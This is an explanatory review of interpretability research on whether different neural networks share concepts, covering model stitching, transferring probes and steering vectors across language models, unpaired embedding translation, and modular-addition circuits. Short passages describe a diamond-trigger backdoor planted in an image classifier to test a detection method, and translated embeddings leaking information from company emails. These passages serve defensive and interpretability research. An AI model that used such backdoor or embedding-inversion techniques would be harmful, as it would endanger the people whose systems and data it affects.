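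This works because the combined network only has to keep ten groups apart. If the front of A puts each colour in its own tight cluster, the stitch can move the red cluster to the region B classifies as "0". In a wide layer, having to match ten cluster centres hardly constrains an affine map. Smith and colleagues replaced the front network with clusters of random numbers, one per class. When they fed these into an ImageNet network, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, accuracy reached 100% at the later layers but was less than 5% at the first two.

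They also joined a network to itself and shifted the labels by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8. This worked too, especially at later layers, as did a version with colours in which red counted as green. A stitch trained this way could connect A's blue to B's green, and you couldn't detect the swap from the accuracy.

A failed stitch is also hard to interpret. When Smith and colleagues joined a network trained on pictures with misleading textures to an ordinary ImageNet network, the combined network was at most 49% accurate, compared with a baseline of 76%. This may be because the first network performed poorly on its own task, or because training failed to find a good stitch.

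*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) recommends fitting the stitch by matching activations, so that its output for a picture is close to the activations B produces for the same picture. This would prevent a swap of blue and green, because the stitch is fitted to turn A's activations for blue pictures into B's activations for blue pictures.

Stitching two networks together can give high similarity even when they rely on different features. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) joined a network that relied on one coloured pixel, which gave away the category, to a network that relied on the object. Every method they used to fit the stitch gave high similarity at the later layers, because the pixel and the object always went together in the pictures.

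To fix this, Athanasiadis and colleagues make a twin of each training picture. They start from random noise and adjust it until the front of A gives almost the same activations for the twin as for the original. If A relies only on the pixel, the twin of a cat picture may contain the right pixel but no visible cat, so B responds to it differently. They train the stitch to reproduce B's responses to the twins, then test it on ordinary pictures. With this change, the similarity between the pixel network and the object network quickly fell to chance, while networks that differed only in seed kept more of their similarity. The researchers tested only image classifiers, and they acknowledge that there is no independent measure of true similarity to check their method against.

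### Moving probes and steering vectors between language models

Research on language models mostly avoids labels when fitting the translator. The researcher fits it to general text and only then uses it to move a particular concept. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, did this for a smaller model A and a larger model B from the same family, using the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. They ran the same text through both models and fitted an affine map:

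h_B ≈ P h_A + c

They fitted a second map in the opposite direction, with a penalty if a round trip changed the activations. Different tools then need different treatment:

- A steering vector v, a direction added to activations to change behaviour, becomes Pv. The constant c drops out because a direction is a difference between two activations, and both contain c.
- For a probe, the researcher maps B's activations into A's space and applies A's probe there.
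- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs both maps. B's activations go into A's space, the SAE reconstructs them, and the reconstruction goes back to B.

On average across eight classification tasks, a probe from the 70-million-parameter Pythia model worked about as well on the 160-million-parameter model as a probe fitted directly to that model. Transferred SAEs were clearly worse than SAEs trained on the larger model, but starting from them reduced the computation needed to train a good SAE by 30 to 50%.

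Whole layers transferred less well. GPT-2 small had an average prediction loss of 3.07 and GPT-2 medium had 2.77 (lower is better). Joining the early layers of the small model to the later layers of the medium one gave a loss of 3.08, no better than the small model alone. For Gemma 2, the same combination had a loss of 3.28, worse than either the small model (2.52) or the large one (2.36).

Steering vectors that made Gemma answer in a particular language worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others. Similarly, in GPT-2, some features tied to meaning transferred well and others hardly at all, while features tied to sentence structure transferred more consistently. The concept of blue is tied to meaning, so the average for all features is a poor guide to whether it would transfer.

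In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) used ten million tokens of text to fit an affine map from the activations of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to those of the 9-billion-parameter one. Vectors translated from the smaller model made the larger one write about dogs, write in French or use capital letters. On most of the multiple-choice tasks tested, translated vectors changed the larger model's answers in much the same way as vectors found in the larger model itself.

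However, their formula adds the map's constant to every translated vector, so part of each vector is the same whatever the concept. The constant can't explain why the dog vector produced text about dogs, but it could contribute to less specific effects. A researcher could check this by translating random directions with the same formula.

Both studies stayed within one model family, whose models share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Bello and colleagues considered transfer between families an open question, and noted that another group had reported mixed or negative results with affine maps. One obstacle is that two tokenizers may split the same sentence differently. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) handles this by pairing each token in one model with the first token in the other that ends at or after the same character.

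Later studies did transfer concepts between model families. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* used a shared dictionary to move a direction for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, from Llama to Qwen. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 pairings of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Its translator learns which layers of one model to combine for each layer of the other, instead of pairing layers in advance. It transferred a steering vector and a probe for false answers better than the alternatives did. For models of similar size, it scored 0.83 out of 1 on one retrieval test, compared with 0.54 for separate linear maps between paired layers. The small dataset, about 1,000 conversations, may have lowered the linear maps' score.

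All these models are still transformers, and they probably learned from much of the same text. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) avoided the shared text in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* by comparing models that had each learned a single language from separate texts. They used sentences and their translations to fit one rotation from an English model to a German one. Then they gave both models prompts about the capitals of different countries, rotated the English model's activations and inserted them into the German model.

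In most cases this made the German model more likely to give the capital from the English prompt, and the success rate was close to that for activations taken from the German model itself. Any rise in that capital's probability counted as a success, which is a weaker test than requiring the model's top answer to change. To test the concept of blue, a researcher could use an English prompt about a blueberry and a German one about a tomato, and check whether "blau" becomes more likely.

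Counting colour words is a crude test, though. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) criticises most earlier work on transferring steering vectors for relying on coarse signs, such as whether a certain phrase appears, and measures whether models solve reasoning problems correctly. A similar test for blue would use questions that depend on colour without asking about it directly, such as which fruit would be hardest to see on a blue plate.

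### Translating without paired examples

So far, every translator has learned from the activations of two networks on matching inputs. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, dispensed with matching inputs. Their method, vec2vec, translates text embeddings, which are vectors that each summarise a whole text. It receives a million embeddings from each of two models, made from different texts, and trains a translator with four goals:

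- Another network should be unable to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones.
- An embedding that goes into a common space and back should return unchanged.
- An embedding that goes from A to B and back to A should also return unchanged.
- Pairs of embeddings should remain as similar to each other as they were before translation.

To test a translation, the researchers checked whether its nearest neighbour among 8,192 real embeddings in the other model came from the same text. By chance, this would happen about 0.01% of the time.

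| Translation | Questions and Wikipedia answers | Medical records |
|---|---|---|
| Stella to GTE | 100% | 100% |
| Granite to GTR | 99% | 60% |
| GTR to E5 | 84% | 1% |
| Granite to CLIP | 35% | – |
| GTE to CLIP | 0% | – |

The first row is weak evidence for the method, because Stella and GTE are built on the same model and their embeddings matched perfectly without translation. The second row is impressive, because untranslated embeddings from Granite and GTR matched about as well as chance. For some pairs of models, another tool also recovered some information from up to 80% of a sample of 50 company emails, using the translated embeddings.

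Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. It also needed a lot of data. For one pair of models, accuracy fell from 92% to 81% with only 50,000 embeddings from one of the models, and to 1% with 10,000.

*mini-vec2vec* (2025) replaced the complicated translator with a linear one. Yang and Cao, in *Generalizable and Composable Multi-Model Embedding Translation*, argue that researchers have mostly tested such translators under easy conditions, and that errors grow when the inputs are unfamiliar or when one translation feeds into another. *From Pairwise to Collective* (2026) makes unpaired translation between pictures and text more reliable by first pooling several models for each.

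*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that success without labelled matches is a sign of structure already present in the data, because the translator can't simply learn which vector goes with which. But vec2vec mainly tests how texts are arranged rather than how a network uses a concept. A translator could also lose information about colour and still find the right text among 8,192, because few texts differ only in colour.

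### When the translator builds the concept

A flexible enough translator can create the concept it is supposed to carry. In an earlier example, a patch was blue whenever exactly one of two units was active, so no weighted sum of the two could detect blue. But if the activations x and y are each 0 or 1, a translator with two units of its own can compute this:

max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x)

The result is 1 for blue and 0 for everything else. B would respond perfectly, even though the translator did the last step of detecting blue. A deeper translator could do all of the detection, starting from the raw picture. Sudakov and colleagues' translator includes a nonlinear part, so its better scores don't necessarily mean that the models share more than a linear map can find.

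Restricting the translator to a linear map helps but isn't always enough. For example, a linear map from a layer that only copies the camera's readings can do the job of the hand-made blue detector described earlier.

A rotation is much less flexible than an affine or nonlinear map because it must preserve every distance. Zhou and colleagues compared all three and found that the more flexible maps reproduced the activations more closely but were worse at finding the matching sentence.

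Another control is to leave blue out of the data used to fit the translator. Suppose A and B each have 500 units, and the fitting data vary in every direction except blue. An affine map could send blue anywhere, so a failed transfer would mean little. A rotation has to keep blue perpendicular to the other 499 directions, so it can only send blue to one of two opposite directions in B. If one of them makes B respond as if to blue, the rotation has predicted something it was not fitted to.

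With real data, a researcher would also have to remove indirect traces of blue, such as sentences about clear skies. Jha and colleagues report a similar result for alveolar periostitis, a dental disease. The term never appeared in vec2vec's training texts, but the translated embeddings preserved its meaning. However, the texts may have included related terms.

Testing with an untrained network shows how much the stitch can do alone. When Bansal and colleagues used a front network with random weights, the penalty was high, especially at later layers, so the results with trained networks did not come from the stitch alone. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests the same comparison as a way to measure unwanted learning by the stitch.

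An untrained network is a hard baseline to beat when the concept is a colour. Random weights mix the camera's readings but often preserve the information in them, so a linear map could probably recover blue from an early layer. If a transfer succeeds in 95% of cases with the trained network A and 90% with an untrained copy, A's training has added only 5 percentage points.

The network with the black-and-white camera is a useful control because it receives no colour information. If a transfer from this network appears to work on outdoor photographs, the translator has probably carried over the concept of sky rather than a colour.

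These controls test the translator and B, but not whether A uses blue. For example, the blue direction from the fruit sorter that sorted by size might still steer the other sorter. The researcher should also remove the direction from A and check whether A's answers change.

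## Can networks that behave alike compute in different ways?

Two networks can both recognise blue, and even respond to each other's blue, while using different steps to get from the picture to the answer. These steps are hard to check in networks that recognise colour, because nobody knows in advance what the steps should be. So researchers have studied the question in networks that learn a kind of arithmetic simple enough to do by hand.

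In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 = 2. The transformers used 59 numbers instead of 12. Some had ordinary attention and others had attention fixed at constant values. Both kinds learned to answer every sum correctly, but apparently by different methods.

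### The clock and the pizza

Both methods start by placing each number on a circle. With 12 numbers, each step is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. A number's coordinates are the cosine and sine of its angle, so 9 is at (0, −1) and 5 is at (−0.87, 0.5).

The clock method adds the two angles, A and B, using a standard rule from trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

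sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60 degrees, the position of the number 2. Each possible answer's score is the cosine of its angle from this point, so 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1. The method has to multiply one number's coordinates by the other's, which attention makes possible.

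The pizza method averages the two points instead. The midpoint of 9 and 5 is (−0.43, −0.25), which lies inside the circle at 210 degrees. All pairs that add up to 2 have their midpoints on the same line through the centre. The midpoint of 1 and 1, for example, is at 30 degrees, directly opposite. Each answer has its own line, and the lines divide the disc into slices. The network has to work out which line the midpoint is on, regardless of the side, and it can do this with absolute values instead of multiplication. Zhong and colleagues give a recipe that starts from the sums of the coordinates, here x = −0.87 and y = −0.5:

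α = (|x| − |y|) / 2 = 0.18

β = (|x + y| − |x − y|) / (2√2) = 0.35

An answer at angle C scores α cos C + β sin C. The scores are 0.40 for answer 2, 0.35 for 3 and 0.34 for 1, so the right answer again scores highest, but by a smaller margin.

The pizza method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 9 and 3 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 10 and 4, although the first pair adds to 0 and the second to 2. More generally, the scores are roughly proportional to |cos((A − B)/2)|, which is 0.5 for 9 and 5 and zero for opposite numbers. The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so numbers far apart on one circle may be close on another. When the researchers removed all but one circle from one pizza network, it was right only 32.8% of the time.

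The shrinking scores also helped show which method a network used. In the network with constant attention, the score of the right answer depended strongly on how far apart the two numbers were. After the researchers isolated a circle, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variance in this network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. A second test measured how the scores changed when each number's coordinates shifted slightly. Under the pizza method, only the sum of the coordinates matters, so shifting either number should have the same effect. The average cosine similarity between the two effects was 0.99 in the network with constant attention and 0.33 in the one with ordinary attention.

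Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with attention of intermediate strength. As attention got stronger, the networks switched fairly abruptly from the pizza algorithm to the clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. But only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles regular enough to pass the researchers' test. The others used arrangements such as lines and three-dimensional curves, which the researchers mostly did not explain.

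### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They call it the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, after an ancient method for splitting a problem about remainders into easier ones. For example, suppose we want the remainder when 9 + 5 = 14 is divided by 12. Dividing 14 by 3 leaves 2, so the answer must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. Dividing 14 by 4 also leaves 2, so the answer must be 2, 6 or 10. The answer is therefore 2, the only number on both lists.

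The exact method doesn't work for 59, which is prime, but the networks do something similar with waves. A unit's activation rises and falls at a regular frequency as the numbers increase, so it favours an evenly spaced group of answers, without a sharp boundary. Units with other frequencies favour other groups, and only the right answer is near the peak of every wave. McCracken and colleagues model the score of a candidate answer k like this:

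score(k) = cos(2πf₁(k − a − b)/59) + cos(2πf₂(k − a − b)/59) + …

Here a and b are the numbers to be added, and f₁, f₂ and so on are the frequencies. With one frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.99, a gap too small to be reliable. With the frequencies 3, 17 and 44, the right answer scores 3 and no wrong answer scores more than 1.94.

A network needs only a few frequencies. According to a theorem in the paper, with seven frequencies picked at random, the right answer has at least a 90% chance of beating every other answer by more than 1.4. Twelve frequencies would be enough for a proportionate margin with 5,900 numbers instead of 59.

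On this view, the clock and the pizza differ only in how they produce the waves. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that search a network of connections in the same order but store their lists differently. As evidence, they fitted simple waves to the units of networks with different architectures and one to four layers. Under many training conditions, the networks remained accurate after they replaced the units' real values with the fitted waves. With 66 numbers, which is not a prime number, the networks also tended to use frequencies for which the exact theorem applies.

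The abstract algorithm doesn't fit every network equally well. One-layer networks without a learned embedding (a table that turns each number into a vector) use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, far more than the handful the algorithm needs. Deeper layers of transformers also contain a more complicated kind of wave, which the researchers had to add to their fits.

A follow-up study, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), questions whether trained networks use the clock method at all. The researchers downloaded a clock network and a pizza network from the earlier study, grouped the units by frequency, and looked at each group's values just before the step that replaces negative numbers with zero. In both networks, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance, and the points filled a disc, as the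 pizza method predicts. In a simpler kind of network, which receives the two numbers side by side, the points formed the surface of a doughnut in four dimensions. The researchers count the disc and the doughnut as one family of shapes because a linear projection turns the doughnut into the disc.

The follow-up probably overstates the similarity when it concludes that the two kinds of transformer are very close under all measures. Its statistics show a "very strong difference" between them on the test of whether both inputs have the same effect. It also reports that some units in the ordinary transformers carry an additional wave that depends on a + b, which it attributes to attention. The clock networks therefore seem to contain the pizza's disc and also something the pizza networks lack.

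Whether the networks are the same depends on what the researcher compares:

| Level of description | Clock and pizza networks |
|---|---|
| Answers | Same |
| Scores for each possible answer | Different, because the pizza's scores shrink when the inputs are far apart |
| Arithmetic that combines the two numbers | Different according to Zhong and colleagues, nearly the same according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
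| Overall strategy | Same according to McCracken and colleagues |

Two networks can both judge blue by the balance of the red, green and blue readings but calculate it differently. One might subtract the red and green readings from the blue reading, while the other calculates a hue angle and checks whether it falls in a certain range. They may make different mistakes on very dark patches, where a hue angle is unreliable, so someone who wants to predict their errors needs to know which calculation each network uses.

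### Testing an algorithm by swapping activations

Causal abstraction is a way to test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. Suppose a researcher thinks that a fruit sorter works out two things, whether the fruit is blue and whether it is small, and answers "blueberry" if both are true. The researcher picks the part of a layer that supposedly stores the answer to "Is it blue?" and tests it in three steps:

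1. Run the network on a picture of a redcurrant and record the activations in that part.
2. Run the network on a picture of a blueberry, but replace the activations in that part with the recorded ones.
3. Compare the result with the algorithm's prediction. The algorithm now has "not blue" and "small", so the answer should no longer be "blueberry".

The researcher repeats this for many pairs of pictures and for both variables. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Some swaps should leave the answer unchanged, such as copying the colour of a blue plum into the run for a blueberry. If those swaps change the answer, the chosen part must store something besides blue.

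*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses this idea to define what it means for a system to carry out an algorithm. The definition allows the network's activations to be translated into new coordinates first. Groups of these coordinates must then respond to interventions in the same way as the algorithm's variables. Under this definition, two networks use the concept blue in the same way if both carry out the same algorithm and blue is one of its variables, even if the networks have different numbers of units.

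A network's activations usually have to be transformed before they can be matched to the steps of an algorithm. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that had learned to tell whether two pairs of objects were alike in one respect, with the objects either matching in both pairs or differing in both. The proposed algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the results. Researchers could not find sets of units that corresponded to these steps, but they found the steps after rotating a layer's activations.

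More flexible translations produce stranger results. Geiger and colleagues imagine a circuit that computes two intermediate values, "the first pair matches" and "the two pairs agree". It never separately computes whether the second pair matches, but this can be worked out from those two values. A suitable translation therefore makes the circuit count as carrying out the algorithm that checks each pair separately. Geiger and colleagues ask whether anyone would want to say this. Because the result depends on which translations are allowed, that choice is part of the claim.

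### Thousands of explanations for one network

An explanation that passes every test perfectly may still not be the only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. The same rule determined whether a patch was blue in an earlier example. The network was small enough for the researchers to search systematically through its possible explanations.

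They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still give every right answer after everything else is removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to label its units as logical steps, such as "and" or "or", that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 536 labellings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

The number is large partly because the same activations can support several labels. Suppose a unit adds the two inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If the researcher counts 1 and 2 as "on", the unit computes "or". If only 2 counts as "on", it computes "and". Both labels can be valid if the later units can be labelled to match.

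Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction. They started with two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for places where interchange intervention accuracy was perfect. They found 159 such places, and both algorithms fitted the network.

The problem got worse in bigger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the typical number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks, perhaps because fewer units were left over. These were toy networks, and a complete search becomes impractical as networks grow. In a larger one that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers could search only the last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits, and nobody can do a complete search in a large language model.

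Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that not everyone needs a unique explanation, since several may be equally useful for predicting or controlling a network. For those who do want a unique one, they suggest stricter rules, such as requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network, including the parts it leaves out. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

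When researchers compare networks, the main danger is finding a difference that isn't real. If one team explains network A with one algorithm and another team explains network B with a different one, the networks may still work in the same way, because each team may have found only one of many explanations that fit. The teams should test both algorithms on both networks, using the same rules and the same allowed translations.

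### When any algorithm fits

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, the explanations multiplied even though the researchers matched variables directly to units. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show what happens if the translation can be any reversible function, however complicated. They prove that any algorithm that solves a task then fits any network that solves it, under these conditions:

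- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital pictures can.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- Every layer has some set of activations that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

The proof works because such a layer still contains the entire input. A sufficiently complicated translation can therefore compute any variable from the activations, then choose new activations that produce the answer the algorithm requires. The translation performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. The same problem can arise with flexible translators between two networks.

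To see whether this happens in practice, Sutter and colleagues trained translations for language models from the Pythia family. The task was to complete sentences such as "Ann and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave the bag to", where the answer is "Ann". With non-linear translations, a proposed algorithm for this task reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% even in untrained models with random weights. It also fitted trained models that were too small to do the task. With linear translations, interchange intervention accuracy followed the largest model's accuracy on the task much more closely, though it was sometimes higher.

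The theorem guarantees that a suitable translation exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples or that it will work on new ones. The learned translations worked on new sentences with names from the training sentences, but their accuracy was low when the names were different. In a separate experiment with a small network, accuracy for one of three algorithms stayed at around 50% even with non-linear translations, probably because these were still not flexible enough.

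If a researcher allows only rotations as translations, the theorem no longer applies, but the test will miss any variable the network stores in a more complicated way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance this risk against the one the theorem raises, and recommend deciding case by case. Their experiments suggest two checks. For blue, a researcher could fit the translation on pictures of fruit and test it on pictures of cars. The researcher could also use an untrained copy of the network as a baseline, as with stitching.

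### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to determine whether two networks use the same algorithm without first working out what it is. Their idea is that two algorithms are the same if every network that carries out one also carries out the other. They turn this into a score called congruity:

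1. Make variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task, so that the algorithm stays the same.
2. Measure whether a version of network A is closer to another version of A than to a version of network B. The distance depends on how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into the other's.
3. Do the same for B, and repeat both comparisons many times.
4. Add the share of comparisons in which A was closer to its own variant to the share in which B was. If the total is t, the congruity is 1 − |t − 1|.

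If both networks use the same algorithm, their variants should be mixed together, so each share will be about 0.5 and the congruity will be close to 1. If each network is closer to its own variant 95% of the time, t is 1.9 and the congruity is 0.1.

Sun and Toneva first tested the method on a task with known algorithms. The networks had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The researchers built six solutions by hand, four that sort the list and check the result and two that count how often the numbers appear. They then made 100 variants of each, with different architectures and weights, and all 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

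Networks with the same solution had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions. The method could therefore distinguish individual algorithms and detect that some were more closely related than others. Again, whether two sorting networks count as the same depends on the level of description, since one may sort in ascending order and another in descending order.

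They then applied the method to language models completing sentences like the one about Ann and Ben. Earlier studies had found that two GPT-2 models use one circuit for this, while Pythia models of various sizes use another. The average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them.

This result agrees with the earlier studies, but it is weaker evidence than the test with hand-built networks. Models in the same family have similar architectures and training data, which could make their activations similar whatever algorithm they use. To make the variants, the researchers also had to know which parts of each model matter for the task. They relied on published circuits for this, but Méloux and colleagues' results suggest that a model may have many valid circuits.

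The method also assumes that the variants are a fair sample of all networks that carry out the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva reason that if two models share an algorithm, suitable changes to one should make it look like the other. But changing the unimportant parts of a trained model may produce only networks similar to it, so two networks with the same algorithm could get a low score.

The formula can also miss a difference. Suppose A's variants form a tight cluster and B's are scattered widely around it. A will always be closer to its own variant than to B, while B may always be closer to A than to another version of B. The shares are then 1 and 0, so t is 1 and the congruity is a perfect 1, even though the two groups are easy to tell apart. Reporting the two shares separately would reveal the difference.

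### Comparing networks on every possible input

All these comparisons use a limited set of inputs, so two networks that seem to behave alike may differ on an untested input. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem with tensor similarity, a score they calculate from the weights alone. It works only for networks that multiply values together where ordinary networks would, for example, replace negative numbers with zero. The output of such a network is a polynomial, a sum of terms such as 3x² or 2xy, so a computer can compare two networks using the coefficients of their polynomials.

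For example, one network might multiply x + y by x − y, while another squares x and y separately and subtracts the results. With x = 3 and y = 2, the first calculates 5 × 1 and the second 9 − 4. Their weights differ, but both output x² − y² for every input, so their tensor similarity is 1. The score is 1 only if one network's outputs are always the same positive multiple of the other's.

In one experiment, researchers added a small black diamond to some training pictures of house numbers and labelled those pictures "9". This gave the trained network a backdoor, a hidden response triggered only by the diamond. Comparisons based on pictures without the diamond did not reveal the backdoor, but tensor similarity detected it and traced it to the output for 9. Tensor similarity also showed that a network learning modular addition was still reorganising internally after it had begun to answer every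 unseen sum correctly.

The measure is better understood as a complete test of behaviour. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues write that it checks whether two networks have "identical internal logic", which is misleading because it is designed to disregard differences in the steps networks use, such as those between the two networks that calculate x² − y². A perfect score for two colour classifiers would guarantee that they give the same answer for every possible picture, but not that both have a separate part for blue.

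### Orderly and disorderly networks

Two networks with the same output can also differ in how well organised their internals are. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that each draw a single picture. Some evolved in an open-ended search, and others learned to draw the same pictures through ordinary training. The researchers could display each hidden unit's contribution as a picture. The evolved networks were much more orderly, while the trained ones had what the researchers call fractured entangled representations.

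"Fractured" means a network handles one thing in several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" means it mixes things that should be separate. The experiment used only small networks that each drew a single picture. The researchers hypothesise that large models have the same problem, and that it makes them worse at generalising and learning new things.

A network could have a fractured concept of blue, with one detector for blue cars, another for blue cloth and a third for blue fruit, and still label every picture in a test correctly. A second network with a single detector for all blue things would give the same answers. If a researcher erased the first network's detector for blue cars, the network would still recognise a blue shirt, but the second network has no separate detector for blue cars to erase. The first network might also fail on a blue object unlike any it had seen in training.

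## If one system has blue and the other does not, what follows?

Suppose the tools work well, and a researcher finds a concept of blue in the system with the colour camera but not in the one with the black-and-white camera. Harwood thinks few people would count this as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis. The cameras explain the difference, so it doesn't show whether blue is a natural abstraction. He worries that defenders of the hypothesis can explain away almost any other missing concept in the same way.

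### Excuses for a missing concept

Besides the senses, *Abstractions are not Natural* discusses three differences between systems that could explain away a missing concept. The first is environment. An inhabitant of North Sentinel Island, whose people have almost no contact with outsiders, probably has no concept of a laptop because they have never come across one. The second is physical limits and selection pressure. A tarantula would not form a concept of Bulgaria no matter how many lectures on Bulgarian history it was exposed to. The third is goals. Honeybees respond to a dance that signals flowers about 40 metres away, while people learn to recognise it only if they set out to study bees.

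If all these excuses are valid, the hypothesis applies only to systems with similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. Harwood doubts that such systems count as a "wide variety". He thinks the claim comes very close to what he calls the Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis, that systems will share abstractions if they are identical.

His pixel game isolates the effect of goals. Systems A and B play on the same 6 by 6 pixel grid, see the same things, and must both keep their programs short. A uses the scoring rule described earlier, while B scores a point for each white pixel on the outer rim and each black pixel in the central 4 by 4 square.

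| Region | Pixels | Colour A wants | Colour B wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half, rim | 10 | Black | White |
| Top half, centre | 8 | Black | Black |
| Bottom half, rim | 10 | White | White |
| Bottom half, centre | 8 | White | Black |

Harwood expects A to develop abstractions for the two halves, and B for the rim and the centre. Neither pair can replace the other, because each half contains 8 central pixels and 10 rim pixels, so knowing which half a pixel is in gives no information about whether it is on the rim. A board that is perfect for A earns B only 18 of 36 points.

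Testing this thought experiment on trained networks would take some care. Both systems need information about the cursor's position. If A has one input for each row and each column, a linear probe can add up the inputs for the outermost rows and columns and check whether the total exceeds 0.5. The probe would find "rim" in A even if A never used it. To test Harwood's prediction, a researcher would have to change the "rim" information inside A and check whether A still flips the same pixels.

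### Do capable systems need the same senses and goals?

In a reply under the post, a commenter who appears to be Wentworth accepts only one of the four conditions as it stands, that the systems must interact with mostly the same environment. According to the reply, they don't need similar senses, but the more their senses differ, the more capable they must be before their abstractions converge. For example, people can't see infrared or hear radio waves, but both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew.

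The reply rejects the conditions on goals and constraints outright. A standard way to falsify the hypothesis would be to show that systems with different goals or constraints fail to converge. This test applies only if the goals and constraints encourage fairly general abilities and the systems acquire them. Weaker or more specialised systems may use only some of the natural abstractions, and they are more likely to use the same ones if they have similar senses or goals.

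On this view, the black-and-white camera can explain the lack of a concept of blue only temporarily. Both of Harwood's systems can interact with the world, so the one with the black-and-white camera could hold a piece of blue glass in front of its lens. A red patch and a blue patch that had looked equally bright would then look different, because the glass lets through more of the light from the blue one. If a highly capable system had the glass, plenty of time and many uses for colour but still never developed the concept, that would count against the hypothesis. A network trained on a fixed set of grey photographs has no way to make this comparison.

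The pixel game is also a weaker counterexample on this view, because neither scoring rule rewards general ability. According to the reply, a system without natural abstractions could in principle simulate the world in full detail, using an enormous amount of computation, or it could use abstractions that don't fit the world and make mistakes. Only reasoning that is both efficient and correct has to rely on natural abstractions. A separate rule for each pixel takes little computation when there are 36 pixels, but with a million, using two rules for two halves would save a great deal.

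However, if researchers treat the lack of a concept as proof that a system isn't capable enough, no system can count against the hypothesis. To avoid this, they would need to measure capability in advance, using tasks that don't depend on the concept.

The reply also includes a more specific prediction, that the natural abstractions in an environment form a discrete set. Different systems may use different members of the set, but their concepts shouldn't vary continuously. Blue is an awkward case because the boundary between blue and green could lie almost anywhere along a smooth range of shades. Another reader points out that distance is a natural abstraction but the metre is not, since other cultures have measured in yards, cubits and stadia. Similarly, hue might be a natural abstraction even if the human category of blue is not.

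The same reader proposed putting A and B on one board. Their goals require different colours for 18 of the pixels, so B would keep undoing some of A's changes, and A would have to learn about the rim and the centre to predict what B will do. The reader calls this a clean counterexample to the claim that systems need similar goals to share abstractions, and it does refute the claim as worded. But A learns about the rim only because B, now part of A's environment, has a goal that depends on it, so the example doesn't show that the grid itself favours any particular abstraction.

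### What people born blind know about colour

Harwood suggested that a deaf-blind person who could only smell would form different abstractions from a sighted person who couldn't smell. One reader objected that deaf-blind people can in practice use all the same abstractions as others, perhaps with a different inner representation. The reader mentioned Helen Keller, who learned to speak, and Tadoma, a method of following speech by placing a hand on the speaker's face. But other people could teach Keller through touch, so her case is less extreme than Harwood's.

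Research on people born blind comes closer to the example of the two cameras. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) reports on experiments by Judy Kim and colleagues with 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people. Half of the blind participants gave yellow as a common colour for bananas, while nearly all the sighted ones did. Yet the two groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both expected two strawberries or two stop signs to share a colour, but were less sure about two books.

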